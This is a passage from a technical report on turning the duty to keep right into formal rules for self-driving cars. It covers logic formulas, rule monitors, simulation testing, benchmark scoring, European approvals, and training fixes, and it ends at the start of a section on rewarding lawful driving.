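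A program takes the lower of two values for "and" and the higher for "or", and it reverses the sign for "not". For "always", it takes the lowest value in the drive. A car that spends 20 minutes at 1.4 m and one second at 2.6 m therefore scores −0.75, the same as a car that spends the whole 20 minutes at 2.6 m. This helps find the worst moment of a drive, but it can't be used to compare how much of each drive was illegal.

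In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) suggest a measure for speeding that avoids this problem. They multiply the time a car spends speeding by its largest excess over the limit. The same method gives 0.75 metre-seconds for the first drive above and 900 for the second.

### As near the edge as practicable

For an edge rule, the programmer replaces the last part of the formula with x − w/2 ≤ m. The right side of the car may then be at most m metres from the edge. The robustness value is m + 0.9 − x, so the result depends heavily on m.

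| Margin m | Source of the figure | Value at 1.4 m | Value at 1.7 m | Value at 2.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | Lower end of the usual German range | 0 | −0.30 | −1.20 |
| 0.66 m | Accepted in Austria on a 5.7 m road | +0.16 | −0.14 | −1.04 |
| 1.0 m | Upper end of the usual German range | +0.50 | +0.20 | −0.70 |

The car at 2.6 m fails in all three rows, and the car at 1.7 m passes in only one. The largest margin allows a lateral position of 1.9 m, which is 5 cm past the middle, so the programmer has to apply the half rule as well.

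A fixed margin is a simplification, since courts consider circumstances such as speed. A car pointing one degree off course drifts 10 cm in a second at 20 km/h and 24 cm at 50 km/h, which is a reason to allow a wider margin at higher speeds. A soft verge or a ditch is also a reason for a wider margin, but the program then needs a way to recognise one and a number of centimetres to add.

If a cyclist is riding near the right edge, the programmer could widen the margin until the car clears the bicycle, or treat the manoeuvre as overtaking. On a 5.5 m road, the wider margin may put the car over the middle, and a formula that changes only the margin would not check for oncoming traffic. Treating the manoeuvre as overtaking is better because the legal conditions for overtaking then apply, but the wording "as far right as possible" does not determine which option to use.

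Maierhofer and colleagues had to choose such numbers for motorways. In their formulas, a car "drives rightmost" if it is within 10 cm of the right boundary of its lane or within 75 cm of a vehicle on its right. They use this condition to keep a path clear for emergency vehicles in congestion. On the example road, it would require a lateral position of 1.0 m or less, so the car at 1.4 m would fail the check, even though German courts usually expect drivers to leave at least half a metre at the edge.

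The term "safe distance" is just as open to interpretation. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that an autonomous car reacts in 0.3 s, so the formula and braking values they chose require a gap of about 10 m between two vehicles travelling at 100 km/h. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) assumes a reaction time of 1 s, which gives about 30 m in the same formula.

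A programmer can avoid forcing a single answer by writing two formulas for each rule, one that detects drives that certainly comply and one that detects drives that certainly do not. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center did this for motorway rules in a workshop paper (in *Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms into Formal Representations*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). For the edge rule, the first formula could accept lateral positions between 1.2 m and 1.4 m, and the second could reject anything above 1.85 m. The car at 1.7 m would satisfy neither formula, so a lawyer would have to decide.

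### What each approach does at a parked car

In the running example, the self-driving car is at 3.2 m when it passes the parked car. The main approaches differ mostly in how they allow this departure from keeping right.

Esterle and colleagues split each German rule into an "if" condition and a duty. They look for exceptions in the traffic code and add each one to the condition as "and not this exception". They found three exceptions to the duty to keep right, for dense traffic, built-up areas and roads with at least three lanes in one direction. The study was about dual carriageways, so all three concern roads with several lanes in one direction, and none applies to the car at 3.2 m.

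A programmer could add "obstruction" to the list, but that would disable the rule. The car would satisfy the formula at 3.2 m and also at 4.6 m, where its left side would be on the far edge of the road. To prevent this, the programmer needs a second formula that limits how far a car may move out and requires it to give way to oncoming traffic.

Albert Rizaldi and Matthias Althoff first expressed part of the Vienna Convention in formal logic so that investigators could establish whether an autonomous car was to blame for a collision. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) then wrote rules in abstract terms, gave each term a concrete definition and verified the definitions in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They also used Isabelle to generate the code that checks a drive against the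 rules.

To cover the parked car, a checkable rule would need a concrete definition of "obstructed", such as a stationary object that leaves less than 2.3 m of the right half of the road free. A width of 2.3 m is enough for the car and half a metre of clearance. A proof could then rule out a mismatch between the definition and the code, which is a common source of software faults, but it could not show that a court would accept the 2.3 m threshold.

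Defeasible logic keeps the exception out of the original rule. Its rules hold by default and give way when a stronger rule applies. The deontic version can also express obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The keep-right rule might look like this:

- Rule 1: on a two-way road, a driver must use the right half.
- Rule 2: if something blocks the right half and nobody is coming, a driver may use the left half.
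- Rule 2 is stronger than rule 1.

At the parked car, both rules apply and the permission overrides the obligation, so 3.2 m is legal. If an oncoming car appears, rule 2's condition is no longer true and the obligation applies again. A programmer can later add a rule about police directions without rewriting either of these.

Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues, in the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, used this logic to encode Queensland's overtaking rules. They first identified the basic terms, the obligations and permissions, and the if–then structure by hand. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) reports that Bhuiyan tested the system on simulated overtaking scenarios, with experts interpreting the results. The logic suits a code full of exceptions, but someone still has to define phrases like "a clear view" for the computer.

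Censi and colleagues use a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority. Each rule is a function that scores how badly each possible drive breaks it, with zero for full compliance. If the rules have a strict order, the planner compares drives on the highest rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties, so there is always a best option, even when every option breaks a rule.

Suppose there is no oncoming traffic and the rules require the car to get past the obstacle, leave at least half a metre of clearance and stay out of the left half of the road.

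| Option | Lateral position | Gap to the parked car | Distance over the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the parked car | 1.4 m | Not passing | None |
| Pass closely | 2.9 m | 0.2 m | 1.05 m |
| Pass with half a metre | 3.2 m | 0.5 m | 1.35 m |
| Pass widely | 3.7 m | 1.0 m | 1.85 m |

With progress ranked first, clearance second and keeping right third, the planner chooses 3.2 m, because a closer pass would break the clearance rule and a wider one would take the car further over the middle than necessary. If keeping right ranks above progress, the car waits behind the parked car forever. Adding a ban on collisions to the top of the first ranking would make the car wait only until oncoming traffic had passed.

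If keeping right ranks above clearance but below progress, the planner chooses 2.9 m. If it could choose any position, it would go almost to 2.7 m, where the two cars touch, because no amount of clearance can make up for one more centimetre over the middle. A programmer can prevent this by adding a rule near the top of the ranking that requires a minimum gap of, say, 30 cm.

Censi and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the planner of nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to get around a stationary vehicle. When they reversed the order, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle. The company's rulebooks had about 15 rules at the time, and they estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They argue that regulators, not engineers, should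 set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate.

### Rules that depend on lanes

Many formal traffic rules refer to lanes, so they are unreliable on roads without them. Maierhofer and colleagues model a road as a set of "lanelets", short mapped segments with a left and a right boundary. They count a car as being in the rightmost lane if it occupies a lanelet with no other lanelet of the main carriageway to its right.

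A mapmaker might record the example road as one lanelet 5.5 m wide. No other lane lies to its right, so cars at 2.6 m and 4.1 m are both in the rightmost lane. The check runs without an error and passes both cars, which is worse than giving no result.

The mapmaker could instead draw an invisible boundary at 2.75 m, since a lanelet does not need a painted line. But the car at 2.6 m still satisfies the rule, because it occupies part of the right-hand lanelet. To catch it, the programmer must also require the car to occupy only one lane, a condition that Maierhofer and colleagues define separately. On a road 3.5 m wide, the 1.8 m wide car would break that requirement wherever it drove, so the programmer would also need an exemption for narrow roads.

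None of this is a mistake in the original work, but it causes difficulty when a developer reuses such a rule on a type of road it was not written for. Maierhofer and colleagues state that they assume motorways with physically separated directions and no junctions, where a car is very unlikely to meet oncoming traffic. In recorded motorway traffic, about 37% of vehicles obeyed every rule the researchers checked. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, later extended the approach to German junctions. Esterle and colleagues also treat keeping right as a choice between lanes, and leave its formula to future work.

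### Prakken's objection

In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in law and artificial intelligence, considers much of the Dutch traffic code well suited to being expressed in logic. The rules are concrete, most have a clear if–then form, and the law usually specifies which rule prevails in a conflict. Software can convert a list of rules with priorities into one with explicit exceptions, so the choice between those two styles matters less than it may seem.

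He argues that logic cannot deal with vague terms, context-dependent terms or unforeseen exceptions. One of his examples is the Dutch duty to keep as far right as possible, which means as far right as is reasonable in the traffic situation, not as far as is physically possible. A general ban on causing danger or obstructing traffic also overrides the specific rules, and nobody can list in advance every situation in which keeping right would be dangerous.

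Prakken's own sample formula changes the rule's meaning. To show how priorities work, he writes Article 3 as a duty to "keep rightmost lane". The Dutch code defines lanes by their markings, so that version would not apply to an unmarked road. Prakken offers it only as a sketch, but a programmer could easily make the same change.

Prakken argues that developers still need formal rules, even for a car that learns from examples, because they must have something to compare its behaviour with. For terms like "as far right as possible", he proposes that developers adopt a policy that complies with the law without capturing its full meaning. Government and industry could agree on such policies, perhaps with help from insurers.

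This is a strong answer to his own objection, at least for lateral position. A judge may have to decide whether 1.7 m was lawful for a particular driver on a particular day, but a self-driving car can avoid the question by driving at 1.4 m. The policy still needs exceptions for parked cars and cyclists, and it can't include exceptions for situations nobody foresaw.

Maierhofer and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that traffic rules are imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence, whereas autonomous cars record their surroundings and can apply exact rules. This may explain some of the vagueness, but German and Austrian judges have weighed the circumstances even when they had the distances in centimetres.

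Collenette and colleagues discuss Prakken and agree that cars need formal rules, but they use the rules only to give advice. They turned the UK Highway Code into 313 rules in Prolog, a logic-based programming language. The car sends the program its beliefs about the situation and its intentions, and receives a list of actions that it "must" or "should" take. The car makes the final decision, even when two pieces of advice conflict. This keeps the rules simple but leaves the difficult judgements to the car. For example, the car has to report whether visibility is "seriously reduced" before the program can advise it to switch on its headlights.

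Westhofen and colleagues provide the best indication of how much of traffic law is hard to formalise. With a carmaker and a law firm, they identified more than 160 German rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111 of them. Most of the rest only defined terms. The work required more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 of these lacked a complete formal definition, about half of them because they were vague legal concepts. But those terms occur in many rules, so only 62% of the 111 were formalised completely. Motorways are among the simplest roads to describe, so formalising the rules for village streets would probably leave more gaps.

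### Can a language model do the translation?

Writing hundreds of formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) had several models translate rules from the German code and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. They built a set of 50 rules with correct translations and gave each model two worked examples. GPT-4 was right 43.75% of the time when it answered directly and 72.91% when the examples showed how to break a rule into parts and reason step by step.

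*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line. The most elaborate prompt made the model identify who must do what, describe the road scene, map it to logic and then write Prolog code.

| Study | Model | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manas and colleagues | GPT-4 | Direct answer | 43.75% |
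| Manas and colleagues | GPT-4 | Step-by-step reasoning | 72.91% |
| Zin and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | From simplified, structured English | 55% |
| Zin and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | From ordinary English | 60% |
| Zin and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Four-stage prompt | 75% |

The gain in the first study is too large to dismiss as luck, but the gain in the second could easily be chance. There, the four-stage prompt corrected four rules that direct translation from ordinary English had got wrong and introduced an error in one that had been right.

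In the 2024 study, GPT-4's formulas were all grammatically valid, and most of its errors were wrong logical connectives, such as "and" in place of "or". Legal English can use "and" where a formula needs "or". A rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" applies at either, since no driver is at both. If a keep-right rule lets drivers leave the right half "when overtaking and when turning left", a literal translation would excuse only a driver doing both at once, and every ordinary overtaking manoeuvre would count as a breach.

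Zin and colleagues found other errors that would affect a keep-right rule. None of the three methods captured the link between a narrow lane and a ban on starting to overtake. The model tended to turn rules about changing situations, such as waiting until a light turns green, into fixed prohibitions. It also did not consistently identify which of two conflicting rules took priority.

Both studies used models far behind the best available in late 2026, so these accuracy figures are probably out of date. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with connectives and exceptions. But GPT-4.1 also translated vague terms into labels such as "safe distance" without giving a number, which is harder to call a mistake because the statute gives no number either. A model could propose a 50 cm margin from German case law, but a developer would still have to decide whether to adopt it.

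## How are gaps between law and behaviour found?

A developer with a formula for the half rule can use it to check the training recordings before training, and then the trained policy's drives. Searches in simulation, public benchmarks and road tests come later and cost more. Most of these methods find only breaches of rules that somebody has written down.

### Comparing the recordings with the policy

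A rule monitor is a program that checks a drive against formal traffic rules. It reports a breach of the half rule when the robustness value is negative and no exception applies. A developer can narrow down the source of a breach by running the same monitor over the demonstrations and over the policy's drives on similar roads.

| Human drivers | Policy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep right | Over the middle | A wrong cue, a perception error or training data from other roads |
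| Often over the middle | Over the middle | The policy copied or averaged the drivers |
| Often over the middle | Keeps right | An explicit rule or other training corrected the habit |

Breach rates alone can mislead. In the earlier example where 60% of drivers keep right, the policy that minimises squared error always drives at 1.94 m, so it breaks the half rule 100% of the time, while the drivers break it 40% of the time. The policy has only averaged the data, but its higher breach rate makes it look as if training introduced a new fault. Comparing lateral positions clearly shows the averaging.

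The comparison also has to cover similar situations. If the recordings come from streets full of parked cars and the policy drove on empty ones, the drivers may have had a legal reason to be at 2.6 m that did not apply to the policy. Even a carefully matched comparison only suggests that the recordings caused the policy's position. To confirm it, the developer can retrain the policy without the unlawful recordings and see whether its position changes.

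### A monitor that runs in the car

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, built a monitor that works while the car is driving. They found 25 articles on driving motor vehicles in China's traffic regulations, split them into 93 smaller rules and tested the method on six of the articles.

Each rule has a trigger, which determines whether the rule applies, and a judgement. For the ban on driving along a lane line, the trigger is that the car's outline overlaps the line, and the judgement is whether the overlap has lasted more than 6 s. Complex rules reuse the results of simpler ones. Overtaking, for example, consists of two lane changes, each of which includes some time on a lane line. The program evaluates only the rules whose triggers are active, and a check took about 1.3 ms in a test vehicle.

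Yu and colleagues took the 6 s threshold, which is not in the law, from aerial recordings of Chinese motorways. In 99% of the lane changes recorded, the vehicle spent no more than 6 s on the line. For rules about hindering others, they looked at when other drivers braked noticeably or swerved. They argue that people will not accept penalties under thresholds that most drivers break.

That is a reasonable argument for a monitor that enforces the law, but the method could hide a specification gap. If 70% of drivers on an unmarked road are at 2.6 m, a threshold that accommodates 99% of drivers will allow 2.6 m. The monitor will then pass any policy that has copied those drivers, even if their position is illegal. Thresholds taken from human driving can be used to detect unusual driving, but not illegal habits that are common.

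Yu and colleagues ran the monitor on recordings of human drivers on motorways and at junctions.

| Rule | Times the monitor checked it | Breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway speed, including minimum speeds | 18,953 | 95.1% |
| Motorway following distance | 18,261 | 84.5% |
| Driving along a lane line | 4,181 | 4.0% |
| Changing lanes too close to another vehicle | 3,729 | 19.3% |
| Running a red light | 12,994 | 4.2% |
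| Turning left too close to oncoming traffic | 5,467 | 1.9% |

The two highest figures mostly result from congestion. Drivers in slow traffic could not reach the minimum speed, which can be 100 km/h in the left lane, or stay 50 m behind the vehicle in front. A developer who sees a breach rate of 95% should check whether the formula lacks an exception before blaming the drivers.

The researchers also installed the monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle and staged three breaches on a motorway test section. The monitor caught all three. In one, the vehicle began to overlap a lane line 30 s into the test, and the monitor reported a breach at 36 s. These tests confirm that the monitor works as designed, but three staged breaches do not show how often it would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic. The monitor wrongly flagged 160 lane changes and missed eight real breaches in the data used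 to set the threshold for cutting in front of another vehicle.

The lane-line rule would never trigger on an unmarked road, because there is no line for the car to overlap. The monitor would report no breach for a car at 2.6 m, and anyone reading the log could mistake that for compliance. A monitor should therefore record "not checked" separately from "passed".

Drawing an imaginary line causes a different problem, because the line needs a tolerance. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the monitor, which used virtual lanes to check how cars crossed a junction. The lanes were exact circular arcs with no tolerance, and the monitor recorded many breaches by ordinary drivers. An imaginary centre line on the example road would need a tolerance at least as large as the error in the car's estimate of its own position.

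### Searching for breaches in simulation

Recordings contain only situations that have already happened. In a simulator, a developer can narrow the road, move a parked car or send someone over a blind crest, and keep changing the scene until the self-driving car breaks a rule.

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) automates this kind of search. A tester supplies a script for the scene, including the weather and the movements of other vehicles and pedestrians, and writes the traffic laws in a language based on signal temporal logic. The driving system then drives through the simulated scene. LawBreaker evaluates the drive against the laws, uses the result to generate new scenes and repeats the process.

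A search like this can work better than random testing because of the robustness value. One example is the policy that learned on wide American streets to stay 2.6 m from the kerb.

| Road width | Robustness value for the half rule |
|---|---|
| 9 m | +1.00 |
| 8 m | +0.50 |
| 7 m | 0 |
| 6 m | −0.50 |
| 5.5 m | −0.75 |

A pass-or-fail check would give the same result for road widths of 9 m and 8 m. The robustness value falls by half a metre between them, which shows that narrowing the road brings the car closer to a breach. The search can then keep narrowing the road until the value is negative.

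A search that looks only for the lowest value may find the same fault hundreds of times, so LawBreaker is designed to find as many different ways of breaking a law as possible. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with the Chinese rule on yellow lights. In one simulated test, the car had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, but it hesitated so long that it crossed on red. In another, it had room to stop but rushed through and caused an accident. A search for breaches of the keep-right rule should similarly look for cars that cut bends or return to the right too late after passing a parked car, as well as cars that always drive in the middle.

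Sun and colleagues tested Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, against 24 Chinese traffic laws. Apollo broke 14 of them, and 173 of the generated test cases also caused accidents. The program searched for scenes in which Apollo would fail, so these numbers do not show how often it fails in normal driving. They date from 2022 and are weak evidence about current systems. The search does not depend on how a driving system works internally, so a developer could use it on an end-to-end system if the simulator's camera images were realistic enough.

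The search results also depend on the choices made in writing the formulas. Chinese law does not specify how soon a car on the stop line must move off when the light turns yellow. Sun and colleagues allowed two time steps, so a car that took three would break their formula but perhaps not the law. On an unmarked road, the language would need a way to measure the distance to the edge. LawBreaker's variable for the current lane gives only the lane's number, its side of the road and its permitted directions, so it cannot distinguish a distance of 1.4 m from one of 2.6 m.

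The car may sometimes fail to keep right even if a search finds no breach, because the search may not have included the scene that causes the problem. When a search does find a breach, the developer still needs to know how often the scene that led to it occurs on real roads.

### What nuPlan and NAVSIM measure

Researchers often compare driving policies on public benchmarks such as nuPlan, one of the best known. Its dataset contains more than 1,300 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore, according to its software documentation, *nuplan-devkit* (patk, 2023). In nuPlan's planning competition, the planner received map information at every simulation step.

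NAVSIM uses part of the same data to test planners that work from camera images. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced its second version. The planner proposes a path for the next 4 s, and the benchmark combines nine scores for that path into one. Five of the scores, including progress, comfort and lane keeping, go into a weighted average. That average is multiplied by the other four scores, which cover collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights, so a zero on any of those four makes the total zero.

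Two of the nine scores concern the car's position across the road. Cao and colleagues define both in their supplementary material:

- **Driving direction:** the benchmark finds the largest distance that the car's centre travels in an oncoming lane within any one second. Less than 2 m gets full marks, 2 m to 6 m gets half, and 6 m or more gets zero.
- **Lane keeping:** the car gets zero if its centre stays more than 0.5 m from the nearest lane centreline for more than 2 s.

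Both scores depend on mapped lanes, and the benchmark switches both off at junctions. NAVSIM's documentation, *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, says the lane-keeping score is switched off because the annotated centrelines at junctions often do not match the markings the sensors detect.

The result on an unmarked road therefore depends on how the mapmaker drew it. If the example road is mapped as a single lane 5.5 m wide, its centreline is at 2.75 m. If it is mapped as two lanes, their centrelines are at about 1.38 m and 4.13 m.

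| Lateral position | Single-lane map: lane keeping | Single-lane map: direction | Two-lane map: lane keeping | Two-lane map: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2.6 m | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 2.9 m | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails at 40 km/h |

On the single-lane map, the benchmark penalises the car that keeps right and gives a full score to the car in the middle. The two-lane map works better, but a car at 2.6 m still passes the direction check because its centre has not crossed the middle of the road, although its left side is 0.75 m past it. This car fails the lane-keeping check and loses 2 of the 16 points in the weighted average, so it scores 0.875 if its driving is otherwise perfect.

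NAVSIM can then restore even those two points, because it ignores a policy's breach if the human driver in the recording got zero on the same check. Cao and colleagues had good reasons for this filter. In one scene, a truck hid a traffic light and the dataset recorded it as red when it was green, so a driver who had done nothing wrong appeared to run it. The filter also removes the penalty when a policy briefly enters the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, as the human driver did.

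But the filter also removes the penalty when a policy has copied an illegal habit. If the recorded driver was at 2.6 m on an empty road, a policy at 2.6 m gets full marks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety". A developer can find these failures by scoring the policy with and without the filter. The two scores differ in scenes where the human driver and the policy failed the same check, and someone can then review those scenes by hand.

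*CodeWAM* (2026), which presents a new end-to-end driving model, still uses the same thresholds of 0.5 m and 2 s but describes them as measured from the route's centreline. The difference matters on the two-lane map, where a car in the middle of the left-hand lane, at 4.13 m, is exactly on the nearest centreline but 2.75 m from the one it should be following.

NAVSIM does have one feature that would suit a keep-right test: besides the recorded scenes, it uses artificial views from places where the human driver did not go, including some up to 2 m to either side. In Cao and colleagues' results from March 2026, six planners submitted by other teams scored between 94 and 97 out of 100 for lane keeping in the recorded scenes but only between 50 and 61 in the artificial ones. These planners are evidently much better at staying near the centreline than at returning to it.

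A developer could place a car at 2.6 m on an unmarked road and see whether it moves back to 1.4 m. This would expose a policy that has learned to keep whatever position the car is already in, which a test starting from a lawful position would miss.

Cao and colleagues also compared NAVSIM's score with nuPlan's score from closed-loop tests, in which the planner's driving determines what happens next. The two scores agreed well across 83 planners, but the comparison excluded lane keeping because nuPlan does not measure it in those tests. The agreement is therefore no evidence that NAVSIM's lane-keeping score predicts where a car will drive.

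### Approval tests in the Netherlands and Belgium

European authorities test driver assistance systems before allowing them on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, examined Tesla's system for more than 18 months and carried out more than 1,000 test runs on test tracks and public roads. RDW says the testing lasted more than 3,000 hours and covered busy city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with the system in Europe, and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its data.

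In an explanation published after a parliamentary debate on 16 June 2026, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Tesla must report to RDW every month instead of once a year.

This is far more testing than any outside group has done, and RDW did not rely only on the manufacturer's figures. But its explanation does not define "relevant incident" or give results for unmarked roads. A car that drives at 2.6 m on an empty road would probably not cause any incident. RDW says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

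American experience cannot fill this gap. When RDW announced the approval, it warned that European and American cars use different software versions whose functions are not directly comparable. A fault that an owner films in Illinois may not exist in the Dutch version, and millions of trouble-free miles in the United States do not show how the Dutch version behaves on a dike road.

Belgium's 5,000 km road test of local differences was a sensible addition. In June 2026, the Flemish transport minister, Annick De Ridder, allowed the system on all Belgian roads without restriction, according to BRF's *Flandern gibt grünes Licht für autonom fahrende Teslas im Normalverkehr*. Reports disagree about whether the testing was finished by then. Tessier (2026), in *Tesla franchit une étape clé en Belgique*, wrote that the authorisation followed the validation of the tests, while Shahan (2026), in *Tesla's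 Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*, wrote that Tesla still had some tests to pass.

Distance alone does not show how thoroughly a test covers rare situations. If 1% of an ordinary 5,000 km drive is on unmarked roads, each 500 m long, the car drives on 100 of them. A planned route that reached a new unmarked road every 10 km would cover 300 in 3,000 km.

### How much does a clean record prove?

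Suppose a car breaks the keep-right rule on a proportion p of unmarked roads. If the roads are independent of one another, the chance that it drives on n of them without a single breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The result is a 95% upper bound on the breach rate.

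| Unmarked roads driven without a breach | 95% upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the car kept right in 300 encounters with unmarked roads, it could still be breaking the rule on one such road in 100. If 30 of RDW's 1,000 test runs had included an unmarked road and the car had kept right every time, the true breach rate could still be about 10%. RDW did not state in its explanation how many runs included an unmarked road.

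A single breach raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The same method gives an upper bound of about 1.3% for Tesla's 20 failures in 2,282 European tests on narrowing roads. That assumes the encounters were independent and the safety drivers noticed every failure.

Encounters are often not independent. If a car drives 30 times on each of 10 roads, it has 300 encounters, but it may do the same thing on a given road every time. The tester has then learned about only 10 roads, and the bound is about 26% instead of 1%. (The 3/n shortcut would give 30%, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

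Encounters on the same road are usually partly correlated. A common correction divides the number of encounters by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of encounters per road and r is the correlation between them. With m = 30 and r = 0.2, the 300 encounters count as about 44 independent ones, and the bound is nearly 7%. A software update can also change how the car behaves, so results from an older version may not count towards the total.

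A safety driver may not regard 2.6 m as a mistake. Unless a rule monitor checks the car's position, even 3,000 encounters without an intervention therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the car follows the keep-right rule.

Crash rates are even less sensitive. As an invented example, suppose ordinary causes lead to one crash per million km, or 24 over the 24 million km that RDW reports. Suppose also that 1% of that distance, 240,000 km, is on unmarked roads, where the car always drives in the middle. If it meets a hidden oncoming car there once every 100 km and one in 1,000 of those meetings ends in a collision, its position adds 2.4 crashes to the 24.

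On unmarked roads, this adds one crash per 100,000 km, which is ten times the ordinary rate. The expected total for all roads rises from 24 to 26.4 crashes, but the actual total commonly varies by about five in either direction by chance, so nobody would notice the problem from the total. A rule monitor could detect it on the first unmarked road.

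## How can the gaps be closed in training and on the road?

A developer can correct a car's lateral position by changing the recordings it learns from, the training objective, how it chooses between paths, or its path as it drives. Each method can move the car from the middle of the example road back into its own half. Most can also leave it stuck behind a parked van unless the developer specifies when it may cross into the other half.

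### Filtering and reweighting the recordings

The most direct remedy is to stop training on illegal driving. In the invented demonstrations used earlier, 70% of drivers have a lateral position of 2.6 m and 30% have one of 1.5 m, so a policy that minimises squared error learns the average, 2.27 m. If the developer removes every recording with a lateral position above 1.85 m, only the drivers at 1.5 m remain, and the policy learns 1.5 m.

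This costs 70% of the data. The discarded recordings also show how people brake for pedestrians and slow down for bends, and the policy loses those lessons too. A developer can avoid the loss by keeping every recording and giving the lawful ones more weight. If each lawful recording counts w times, the average is

x = (0.7 × 2.6 + 0.3w × 1.5) / (0.7 + 0.3w),

which falls to 1.85 m when w = 5. A policy that minimises absolute error needs less help. It moves to 1.5 m as soon as w exceeds 2.33, because the lawful recordings then outweigh the others.

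A filter that checks only lateral position also discards lawful exceptions. A driver at 3.2 m beside a parked car may be obeying the law, but the filter would remove the recording, and the training data would contain no examples of passing a parked car. The filter therefore needs to apply the whole formula, including its exceptions.

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training on lawful demonstrations can help. Its simulator tests whether a planner obeys 34 kinds of traffic sign. Standard planners obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of scenes. The researchers then added explicit constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, to eight planners and ran them through 23,200 training scenes. From each scene, they kept at most two drives in which the planner obeyed the sign and reached the destination. Training PlanT-2,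 one of the standard planners, on these drives raised its success rate from 5.9% to 72.3%.

Filtering explains only part of the improvement. Smirnova and colleagues also told the network which sign applied and gave extra weight to the moments when the sign mattered. They also trained it on each scene from a starting point 1 m to the side, keeping the original path as the correct answer. On the example road, this would mean starting at 2.5 m and learning to return to 1.5 m. A policy trained only on filtered recordings would get no practice at returning, because the car in them is always in the right place.

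The retrained planner obeyed the sign in 96.6% of test scenes. In 24.7% of scenes it obeyed the sign but failed to reach its destination, though retraining raised the overall share of scenes in which it reached its destination from 56.1% to 74.8%. The benchmark covers only rules that have a sign, so it does not test keeping right on an unmarked road.

### Penalising illegal positions

A developer can also leave the recordings alone and add a penalty to the training objective. With a squared penalty of weight λ on any excess over 1.85 m, the policy minimises

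(x − 2.27)² + λ(x − 1.85)²

for positions above 1.85 m. The minimum is at x = (2.27 + 1.85λ)/(1 + λ).

| Penalty on the excess over 1.85 m | Weight | Learned lateral position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.27 m |
| Squared | 1 | 2.06 m |
| Squared | 9 | 1.89 m |
| Squared | 99 | 1.854 m |
| Proportional | 0.5 | 2.02 m |
| Proportional | 0.84 or more | 1.85 m |
| Hard constraint | Not applicable | 1.85 m |

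The squared penalty never brings the car fully back into its half, because close to the limit another centimetre over the middle adds almost nothing to the penalty, while the demonstrations still pull the car to the left. A penalty proportional to the excess keeps the same strength all the way to the limit. If it is stronger than the pull of the demonstrations at 1.85 m, which is 2 × 0.42 = 0.84, the car stops exactly at the limit.

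Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues faced the same choice with a planner built at TORC Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and described in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). The planner finds a path by minimising an objective function that includes penalties for breaking nine families of rules. The researchers chose squared penalties because their solver handled them more reliably, and accepted that small breaches would carry almost no penalty.

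In simulation on 150 scenes recorded by Waymo, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. But compliance with speed limits fell by 2.3 points, and compliance with the rule to stay on the drivable surface fell by 2.1, mainly in scenes where the planner's path differed most from the human one.

The planner applies these penalties every time it computes a path. A penalty in a training objective works less directly, because it shapes the network's behaviour on the training roads but nothing enforces that behaviour on a new road.

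A target of 1.85 m is poor even if the car meets it exactly, because it leaves no margin for error at the middle of the road and 95 cm of unused road on the right. Moving the threshold helps more than increasing the weight. A squared penalty that starts at 1.4 m, with a weight of 9, gives 1.49 m.

### Rewarding lawful driving

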